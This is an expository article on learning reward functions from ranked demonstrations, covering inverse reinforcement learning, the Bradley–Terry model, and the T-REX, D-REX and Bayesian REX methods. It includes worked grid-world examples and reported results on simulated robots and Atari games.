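# Learning reward functions from ranked demonstrations: Bayesian reward extrapolation and the value of preference data

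## Demonstrations, rewards and rankings

Reward learning from ranked demonstrations is a machine-learning technique for teaching a robot or program a task without a predefined numerical goal. Someone ranks a handful of recorded attempts at the task from worst to best. The program fits a scoring rule that gives better attempts higher totals, then trains itself to maximize its score. Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo, Scott Niekum and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known versions, T-REX, D-REX and Bayesian REX, in 2019 and 2020. Even if all the attempts are mediocre, the program may outperform them by learning what made some better than others.

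### States, actions and returns

Suppose a small robot starts in the southwest corner of a room. Its charging dock is four tiles to the east along the south wall, and a puddle covers the three tiles in between. The rest of the floor is dry. The robot makes ten moves, one tile at a time, and once it reaches the dock it stays there.

The robot's *state* is the tile it is on, and its *actions* are the moves it can make. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is. In this example, the dock gets +1, a wet tile −1 and a dry tile 0. One recorded run is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards along it is its *return*. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, which this example doesn't need. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the rules by which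 actions change the state.

| Route | Steps on the dock | Steps on wet tiles | Steps on dry tiles | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the puddle | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Through the puddle | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Wide detour | 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The three middle columns are the trajectory's *feature counts*, written Φ. The return, $w^T\Phi$, is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its weight (1, −1 and 0). This linear form can represent many reward functions, because the features can be complicated functions of the state, including the outputs of a neural network.

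Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return, usually by trial and error. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Few tasks have a reward this easy to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the curb and several other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors.

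### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

If the goal is hard to write down, a person can show how to do the task instead. A *demonstration* is a trajectory offered as an attempt at the task, good or bad. There are two standard ways to learn from one.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated state. It takes little compute, but its errors can compound. A small error can take the policy into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow and its next error is likely to be larger.

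Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, then runs reinforcement learning on it. In the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown describes the difference between copying behaviour and IRL as the difference between asking "How?" and asking "Why?". A learner with the right reward function can recover from an unfamiliar state by making a new plan.

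Neither method tends to do much better than the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator drives the robot straight through the puddle, for a return of 4. The clone does the same. An IRL method that assumes the demonstrator acted optimally has to find a value $w$ for wet tiles that makes the puddle route the best one. With the dock fixed at 1 and dry floor at 0, that means $7 + 3w \ge 5$, so $w$ is at least −2/3, which excludes the true value of −1. The learner therefore underestimates the penalty for wet tiles, and even perfect planning with that reward gives a return of only 4.

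Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy whose feature counts match the expert's. If the counts match, so do the returns, whatever the true reward weights are, so the learner never has to find those weights. The learned policy is therefore as good or as poor as the expert. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe standard IRL as looking for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, whereas their method, T-REX, looks for one that "explains" the ranking.

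Imitators usually do no better than their demonstrator, but there are exceptions. In the D-REX paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) tested cloning on seven Atari video games and two simulated robots, using deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The clones mostly scored close to the demonstrator's average, with 83.4 against 85.5 on the racing game Enduro and 530 against 524 on Seaquest. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the clone did far worse, scoring −116 against 188. But on Q\*bert it averaged 1,014, when the best demonstration had scored 850. The paper also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL beat the best demonstration on only one of the nine tasks, the hopping robot Hopper,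 where it scored 2,700 against 1,168. Neither method is designed to outperform the demonstrator, and in these tests they rarely did.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

A second problem with IRL is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose the driver takes the best route, around the puddle. That route is optimal under the reward function above, under the same function multiplied by ten, and under one with +10 for the dock, −10 for water and −1 for dry floor. It is also optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because every route then returns 0. The all-zero reward therefore fits any behaviour by any demonstrator, but it is useless as a guide to action. Adding the same constant to every state's reward also leaves the optimal routes unchanged, as long as every run has the same length.

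Some of these alternatives are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by ten, which doesn't change how any two routes compare. Others matter a good deal. From the dry route alone, a learner can infer that the penalty for a wet tile is at least two thirds of the reward for a step on the dock, but not how much larger it is. Water might be slightly worse than that or it might destroy the robot, and the difference will matter when the only way to the dock is wet.

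Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A ranking shrinks that set. Any strict preference between two trajectories rules out the all-zero reward, because the two returns must differ. In the puddle room, the ranking "around, through, detour" also limits the value of water to between −4/3 and −2/3, whereas the best route alone bounded it on only one side.

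### Bayesian IRL and its inner loop

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) set out to measure the ambiguity about which reward function explains a demonstrator's behaviour. In their example, one action leads at random to any of three states, and a demonstrator keeps returning to take it. A high reward on any one of the three states would explain this behaviour. They therefore argued that a method should return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one.

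This takes a model of how someone with a given reward function would behave, and theirs leaves room for mistakes. Write $Q^*_R(s,a)$ for the return that an agent can expect under reward function $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The model has the demonstrator choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,a))$. For a set $D$ of observed state–action pairs, the likelihood is then

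$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

where $b$ runs over all the actions available in $s$. The number β expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. In the robot's starting corner, going north is worth 5 and going east into the water is worth 4. With β = 1 the model gives the move north a probability of 73%; with β = 5, more than 99%. A Bayesian learner that watches the driver enter the puddle therefore keeps −1 as a possible value for water, only a less probable one.

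Multiplying the likelihood by a prior $P(R)$, which represents the learner's initial assumptions, gives the *posterior* up to a constant: $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. For problems of interest, the posterior has no convenient formula, so researchers draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler starts at some reward function and proposes a small change. It then accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the posterior at the two reward functions, in which the unknown constant cancels.

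Most of the computation goes into $Q^*_R$, which can't be read from the demonstrations because it is the solution to the whole task under reward function $R$. If the value of water changes from −1 to −0.5, the best route switches from around the puddle to through it, and Q-values change all over the floor. MCMC therefore has to solve the task again for each candidate reward function, and it needs thousands of candidates.

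Ramachandran and Amir reduced the planning needed for each candidate reward. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps the current optimal policy and updates it with a few planning steps whenever a proposal makes it suboptimal. This was enough for test problems with 10 to 1,000 states, but it doesn't help with an Atari game, where the state is a screen image. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, the Bayesian REX paper, that reinforcement learning on complex visual tasks can take hours or days. At one hour per candidate, a chain of 10,000 proposals would take more than a year.

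Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample Q-values and derive the reward from them, which takes far less computation than deriving Q-values from the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also models uncertainty over the optimal Q-values directly, but avoids MCMC on the grounds that it scales poorly to higher dimensions. Both methods use ordinary demonstrations, whereas Bayesian REX uses ranked ones.

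### The Bradley–Terry model

The data are *pairwise preferences*, statements that one trajectory is better than another. A full ranking of $m$ trajectories contains $m(m-1)/2$ of them, so three routes give three preferences and twelve would give 66. To connect preferences with rewards, nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write $R(\tau)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau$ under reward function $R$, and $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ for the judgement that $\tau_j$ is the better of the two. Then

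$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\tau_j) - R(\tau_i))}}$$

The preference probability depends only on the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Here β expresses confidence in the preference labels, whereas in Bayesian IRL it expressed confidence in the demonstrator's actions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

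Take the three routes, with returns of 5, 4 and 3, and set β = 1. The model gives each neighbouring pair in the ranking a probability of 0.73 and the outer pair 0.88. Multiplied together, they put the likelihood of the whole set of preferences at about 0.47. Under the all-zero reward each pair is a coin flip and the product is 0.125. So the all-zero reward remains possible in this softer, probabilistic version, but at about a quarter of the likelihood. (Multiplying treats the three preferences as independent evidence. Preferences read off a single ranking are not independent, since two of these imply the other, so the calculation probably overstates how much the learner knows.)

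The same change that took so much computation before now takes very little. Setting the value of water to −0.5 and multiplying the feature counts by the new weights gives returns of 5, 5.5 and 3. The probability of preferring the path around the puddle to the path through it drops to 0.38, which lowers the candidate's likelihood. This step requires no planning and no movement by the robot. The learner still has to run reinforcement learning once at the end to turn the finished reward function into a policy, but it no longer needs thousands of runs inside the loop.

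### Where the ranked data came from

Methods in this area use three kinds of data, and what a method can learn depends heavily on which kind it has. *Unranked demonstrations* are recorded attempts with no judgement attached, and are the usual input to cloning and IRL. *Ranked demonstrations* are recorded attempts plus an ordering, both fixed before policy training starts. *Comparisons collected during training* are judgements a person makes about the learner's own behaviour while the policy is still changing.

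The line of work that led to Bayesian REX began with people judging the learner's own behaviour. In Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot demonstrates a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the robot fits an estimate of policy quality to the ranking, and the cycle repeats. The expert must be able to recognise the better of two behaviours but need not be able to perform the task. The authors estimated that a person would have the patience to give between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long.

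T-REX (2019) moved the human judgement ahead of policy training by having people rank demonstrations. D-REX, later the same year, generated the ranking automatically by adding noise to a cloned policy and assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. Both methods return a single reward function and don't indicate how many others would fit the ranking equally well. Bayesian REX (2020) used the Bradley–Terry likelihood in MCMC to return a distribution over reward functions.

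## Learning a reward from a ranking: the T-REX method

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) first trains a neural network to assign higher returns to higher-ranked demonstrations, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned rewards. The demonstrations only need to contain states, so a video of someone playing a game is enough, even without a record of which buttons the player pressed.

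### The pairwise loss

Write $r_\theta(s)$ for the reward that the network gives to state $s$, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the sum of those rewards along trajectory τ. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}} = \sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(R_\theta(\tau_j) - R_\theta(\tau_i))}\right)$$

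Each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability for one pair, with β set to 1, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood of the ranking. The ranking of the three routes in the puddle room had a likelihood of 0.47, which is a loss of 0.75. A pair with equal returns adds 0.69 to the loss. A pair adds almost nothing if the higher-ranked trajectory has a much higher return, and roughly the difference in returns if it has a much lower one.

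The blogger danieltakeshi, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, shows that this loss is the binary cross-entropy used in classification. Each example is a pair of trajectories, the two classes are "first is better" and "second is better", and the predicted returns are their scores. A tie has a target of one half for each class.

Turning IRL into classification removes the planning that makes Bayesian IRL slow. A classifier needs only a fixed set of labelled examples, so the reward network can train on recordings without a robot, a simulator or any knowledge of how actions change the state. T-REX needs access to the environment only in the second step, where it solves a single reinforcement learning problem. However, the network trains only on states that the demonstrators reached, and the method has no way to correct the error if the policy later finds a state where the predicted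 reward is far too high.

### An example with three demonstrations

Suppose a game has two features, coins collected and jumps made. Demonstration A has feature counts (1, 4), B has (3, 3) and C has (4, 5). Someone ranks C best, B second and A worst. A linear reward has one weight for coins and one for jumps. The table gives each pair's difference in returns, followed by its loss.

| Pair | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (2, 0) |
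|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 2, loss 0.13 | −1, loss 1.31 | 4, loss 0.02 |
| C over A | 3, loss 0.05 | 1, loss 0.31 | 6, loss 0.00 |
| C over B | 1, loss 0.31 | 2, loss 0.13 | 2, loss 0.13 |
| Total loss | 0.49 | 1.75 | 0.15 |

A reward for coins ranks all three pairs correctly. A reward for jumps ranks B and A in the wrong order, and that one mistake accounts for most of its loss.

Training finds good weights in small steps. For each pair, a step moves the weights toward the better trajectory's feature counts and away from the worse one's, in proportion to the probability that the current weights give to the wrong ranking. The differences in counts for the three pairs are (2, −1), (3, 1) and (1, 2). At starting weights of (0, 0), the wrong ranking of each pair has probability one half, and the loss is 2.08. Half the sum of the differences is (3, 1), so the first step raises the weight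 on coins three times as much as the weight on jumps. As the weights improve, the pairs they already rank correctly have less effect on the next step.

### The ranking does not fix the scale

Doubling the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 0) cuts the loss from 0.49 to 0.15, and multiplying them by ten cuts it almost to zero, although all of these rewards rank the demonstrations identically. Doubling always lowers the loss of a reward that ranks every pair correctly, so the loss has no minimum, and the weights keep growing until training stops or a penalty limits them. If the reward gets a pair wrong, doubling can raise the loss, as it does for the jumping reward, from 1.75 to 2.27.

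*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons without noise leave the positive scale of the reward undetermined, because they contain only ordinal information, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also provide information about the size of the differences. For example, if four people compare the same two runs and three prefer the second, the best-fitting difference in returns is log 3, or about 1.1. A strict ranking has one label per pair and no disagreements, so it can't be used to estimate the size of a difference in this way. The confidence parameter β doesn't determine the scale either, because changing it has the same effect as rescaling the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

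Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but deep reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the size of its rewards, so T-REX rescales them before training the policy. Bayesian REX fixes the scale directly by giving the weight vector a length of 1.

### Training on snippets

Twelve demonstrations contain only 66 pairs, which is very few examples for a network that takes screen images as input. T-REX creates more examples by picking two demonstrations at random, taking a snippet of equal length from each, and labeling the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 6,000 pairs of snippets between 50 and 100 observations long, where an observation is a stack of four frames. For simulated robots, they used 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets.

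Some of these labels will be wrong, because a snippet from the worse run can show better play than one from the better run. A large sample averages out random errors, but one type of error is systematic. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Late in a poor run, more bricks may be gone than early in a good run, and comparing those two moments would train the network to assign a higher reward to an intact wall. For Atari, T-REX therefore requires the better run's snippet to start no earlier than the worse run's. The paper reports that this worked better than choosing the snippets freely, probably because it removes the misleading pairs and favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

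As a side effect of this rule, the winning snippet tends to come from later in the game, so anything on the screen that changes with time helps to predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with playing well.

In the racing game Enduro, a reward trained on short snippets led to a policy that scored no points, so the paper instead used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete runs, keeping one frame in every three to six.

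The screen also shows the score, and a network could predict the ranking from the score alone. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives in every game, along with other revealing displays, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider and the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

### From the reward network to a policy

For the simulated robots, T-REX trains an ensemble of five networks on different random sets of pairs to guard against overfitting. The networks' outputs may differ in scale, so the method divides each output by its standard deviation before averaging them. It also adds a standard penalty for large joint forces. This penalty uses a little outside knowledge about the task, but the paper's tests showed that it doesn't produce forward movement on its own.

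For Atari, T-REX uses a single network and passes its output through a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the rewards to a manageable size, but it also makes them all positive. Outputs of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, so ten steps in a state that the network rated as bad, with an output of −2, add 1.2 to the total reward instead of subtracting 20. A policy that would have done best by ending the game now does better by continuing.

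In the last step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on the learned reward as it would on a real one. In the Atari experiments, PPO ran for 50 million frames.

### Why trajectory length matters

Suppose that a constant $c$ is added to the reward at every step. A trajectory with $T$ steps then has a return of $R(\tau) + cT$, and the difference between two trajectories becomes

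$$R(\tau_j) - R(\tau_i) + c\,(T_j - T_i)$$

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the loss if the two trajectories are equally long, because the constant cancels. Otherwise, it acts as a reward or a penalty for length.

Now suppose that demonstrations A, B and C lasted 10, 12 and 14 steps. A reward of 1 for every step gives returns of 10, 12 and 14. It ranks all three pairs correctly, with a loss of 0.27, and doubling the reward lowers the loss to 0.04. These rankings therefore give no reason to prefer a reward for coins over a reward for survival. A long, bad run near the bottom of the ranking would distinguish the two, but in many games such runs are rare because bad players die early. In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues measured four policies of increasing skill on Beam Rider and found that average game length rose with skill, from 1,373 steps to 2,965.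 A policy that does nothing can exploit this correlation.

Using snippets of equal length solves only part of this problem. A constant added to the reward at every step cancels from every comparison, so the network can't lower its loss by learning a flat bonus for survival. But this also means the data don't determine the constant, and the network ends up with an arbitrary one. That makes no difference in the puddle room, where every run has ten moves. In a game that ends when the player dies, a high constant favours staying alive and a low one favours dying quickly. The sigmoid makes every reward positive, which favours staying alive.

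Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on summed rewards may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies when trajectories from the same state can differ in length. This holds even with unlimited preferences over equally long segments. They propose a model in which people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones. The regret model doesn't have this weakness, and it predicted their human subjects' preferences better. It also takes more computation, because regret depends on the value of acting optimally from each state, and finding that value requires the planning that T-REX avoids. Knox and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries a fix for the summed-reward model that needs less computation, adding 50 segment pairs with synthetic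 labels to compensate for the missing constant.

Another option is to make every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 because an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. They also shifted their learned rewards to average zero. The documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, warns that in some common test tasks with variable-length episodes, a learner only has to get the sign of the reward right. By default, the library blocks several reward-learning algorithms from running on such tasks.

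### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The task is to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a PPO agent as it learned the task from the true reward. The researchers saved a copy of the agent at regular intervals, recorded one run of 1,000 steps from each copy, and ranked the runs by their true returns. They kept only the worst runs, in two or three stages of increasing quality. For HalfCheetah, the stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 runs.

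The comparison methods were GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the demonstrator's actions from changes in state and then copies them. The table shows the average distance travelled.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
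| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

T-REX went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. On Hopper, it came close to the distance of 15.9 that PPO reached with the true reward. It fell further short on HalfCheetah, where PPO with the true reward travelled 199. The learned gaits resembled the demonstrated ones. T-REX learned to crawl faster from the first-stage demonstrations, in which the robot crawled, and learned a nearly optimal gait only from the third-stage demonstrations.

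The exception was Ant, where T-REX covered only 7.3 with 40 demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6. The paper attributes this to a weaker correlation between predicted and true returns. The researchers measured that correlation by comparing the two on trajectories much better than any demonstration. Where predicted and true returns rose together, the policy usually surpassed the demonstrator. This diagnostic is useful in a benchmark, but it requires the true reward, which a real user of T-REX doesn't have.

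The documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library with a separate implementation of T-REX, reports a test on the game Lunar Lander in which the best demonstration scored about −50 and the T-REX agent reached 200.

### Results on Atari

The Atari tests covered eight games, with 12 demonstrations each. The demonstrations again came from partly trained PPO agents and were ranked by true score. GAIL received better data than T-REX, namely ten runs, including actions, from the agent that had produced the best demonstration.

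The last column below comes from the D-REX paper, where Brown and colleagues ran PPO with only a reward of +1 for every step. They were worried that the positive rewards from D-REX's sigmoid might be enough to do well at games in which staying alive matters. The scores are also informative about T-REX, which uses the same sigmoid and the same 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | +1 per step |
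|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each T-REX score is the average over 30 games for the best of three training runs with different random seeds. Choosing the best run requires knowing the true score, so someone using T-REX without access to it should expect somewhat worse results.

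A reward of +1 per step, shown in the survival column, was enough to beat the best demonstration given to T-REX in five games, although only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. This makes some of T-REX's wins less impressive. In Beam Rider, the survival reward also beat T-REX, so T-REX's result there is weak evidence that the network learned what makes for good play, even though it looks like one of the clearest successes.

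The other games provide better evidence. T-REX outscored the survival reward in six of the seven games where both results exist, and in Breakout it scored three times as much. Enduro and Seaquest are the most convincing, because the game continues even if the player does nothing. The survival reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while T-REX scored 586.8 and 747.3.

The learned rewards also seem to reflect more than survival. Brown and colleagues searched for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted reward. In Breakout, the highest-rated screen had many bricks missing and the lowest-rated one had none. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen showed every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact, which no demonstration had achieved. Predicted returns also tracked true scores well beyond the range of the demonstrations in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest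 and Space Invaders.

In the other three games, the learned rewards tracked the true scores less well, and the outcome was different in each. In Hero, where the player moves through a maze, blows up walls and rescues people, T-REX scored zero.

In Pong, T-REX scored −2.0, which was better than the best demonstration's −6, but the agent was still losing. The learned reward had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long games in which neither side gained much of a lead. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017 when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

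In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. The D-REX paper describes a known loophole in this game that allows nearly unlimited points. Training on the survival reward also produced a score of 17,073.8, so a high score in Q\*bert is poor evidence of a good reward function.

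### Demonstrations by human players

Partly trained agents may not make the same kinds of mistakes as people, so Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings of novice human players from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, again using 12 demonstrations for each game. They still ranked the runs by true score, so the experiment did not test rankings based on human judgement, which are noisier.

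| Game | Best human demonstration | Average human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 |

T-REX more than doubled the best novice score in three games. In Ms Pacman it did worse than the average novice, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero. Both are maze games in which the player must balance several aims, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. The paper groups them with Hero as a type of task that T-REX could not yet learn.

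## Where the ranking comes from and how many errors it can bear

The rankings in the experiments so far came from the true score, which someone using T-REX on a new task would not have. In practice, a person has to judge the demonstrations, or a rule has to rank them. Researchers have tried ranking later attempts by an improving learner above earlier ones, and ranking runs with less random noise above runs with more.

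### Human judges

Brown and colleagues collected human judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers read a short description of a game's goal, watched two demonstrations side by side, and picked the better one or answered "Not Sure". The demonstrations were the same 12 runs per game as in the main Atari experiments, which gave 66 pairs per game. Each pair received six labels, and the most common answer became the training label. They dropped pairs with a tied vote or a "Not Sure" majority, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game.

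| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
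| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. With the true ranking, it also did so in Pong and Enduro, for a total of seven. In Enduro, 24 of the 58 worker labels were wrong, not much better than guessing, and the policy trained on them scored almost nothing.

In Beam Rider, the score didn't drop even with 37% of the labels wrong, but this is weak evidence that label errors are tolerable, because the survival reward of +1 per step scored even higher there. Seaquest is a better test because the survival reward scores almost nothing in that game. With about one label in five wrong, T-REX still beat the best Seaquest demonstration, but only by 9%.

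According to the paper, these accuracies are probably a lower bound for human judges, because the workers had not performed the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random. People ranking their own demonstrations would probably do better.

### Wrong pairs in a controlled test

The Mechanical Turk experiment varied the game and the error rate together. To vary the error rate alone, Brown and colleagues took the nine worst Hopper demonstrations, sorted them by true return, and repeatedly swapped adjacent demonstrations at random. They measured the error rate as the share of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, and trained nine times at each noise level. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs, or five or six of the 36, were in the wrong order.

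The percentage may overstate how hard the test is, because swapping neighbours mostly reverses pairs of similar quality. A careless judge might also rank the worst run above the best.

The effect of an error also depends on which pair is mislabeled. In the earlier example with coins and jumps, the correct ranking was C, B, A, and the first training step raised the weight on coins three times as much as the weight on jumps. If the judge swaps C and B, the first step still raises the weight on coins and lowers the weight on jumps. If the judge swaps B and A instead, the first step raises the weight on jumps twice as much as the weight on coins, and a reward for jumping then fits all three labels. B and A are the only pair that coins and jumps rank differently, so the learner depends entirely on that label to tell the two apart.

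More demonstrations would give the learner other pairs that separate coins from jumps. More snippets from the same demonstrations would help much less, because every snippet pair takes its label from the ranking of the demonstrations. If two demonstrations are ranked in the wrong order, every snippet pair drawn from them repeats the error.

### Time order

If a learner improves with practice, the order of its demonstrations gives a rough ranking without anyone having to rank them. Brown and colleagues took the demonstrations from their simulated-robot experiments, which a PPO agent had produced during training, and ranked them by when they were produced instead of by true return.

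T-REX again travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of eight cases. On HalfCheetah, the time-based ranking led to distances of 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7 in the three stages, close to the 46.9, 61.6 and 143.4 from the true ranking. On Hopper, the time-based ranking did worse than the true ranking in two of the three stages. In the last stage it led to a distance of 11.2, compared with 15.8 from the true ranking and 12.6 from GAIL. T-REX failed on Ant's second stage under both rankings.

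These demonstrations suited the method because a reinforcement learning agent tends to improve fairly steadily, while a person may tire, or try something new and do worse for a while. The researchers also used the true returns to choose which runs to include, though not to order them.

### D-REX: ranking by added noise

Time order is no use for a set of recordings by someone who wasn't improving. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation) starts from unranked demonstrations, which can all be of similar quality, and makes worse ones by spoiling a copy of the demonstrator. It has five steps:

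1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a series of noise levels ε. At each step of a run, the clone's action is replaced by a random one with probability ε.
3. Record several runs at each noise level.
4. Label every run with less noise as better than every run with more. Runs at the same level are not compared.
5. Run T-REX on these labels.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues started with 10 demonstrations and recorded 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 to 1. Those 100 runs give 4,000 labelled pairs, compared with 66 in the T-REX experiments. For the simulated robots, they cloned a single 1,000-step demonstration and recorded five runs at each of 20 noise levels.

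D-REX saves the judge's time, but it needs the demonstrator's actions for cloning, which T-REX can do without. It also needs access to the environment before reward learning starts, to record the noisy runs.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse. If both hold, features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, those that become more common are probably bad, and those that stay equally common probably don't matter.

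This reasoning can lead us to mistake a habit for a goal. Suppose a player jumps constantly for no reason. The clone collects 4 coins and makes 5 jumps, a half-random version collects 2 and makes 3, and a fully random one collects 1 and makes 1. Noise disrupts the jumping along with the coin collecting, so a reward for jumps ranks all three runs correctly and has a lower loss than a reward for coins. A human judge who saw a run with many jumps and few coins could correct this, but adding noise to this clone is unlikely to produce such a run.

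### Why noise should add mistakes

The D-REX paper supports its second assumption by counting suboptimal actions. Here β is the probability that the clone takes the optimal action, not the confidence parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. The calculation assumes that β is the same in every state, that each state has exactly one optimal action among $|A|$ actions, and that mistakes don't affect which states come next.

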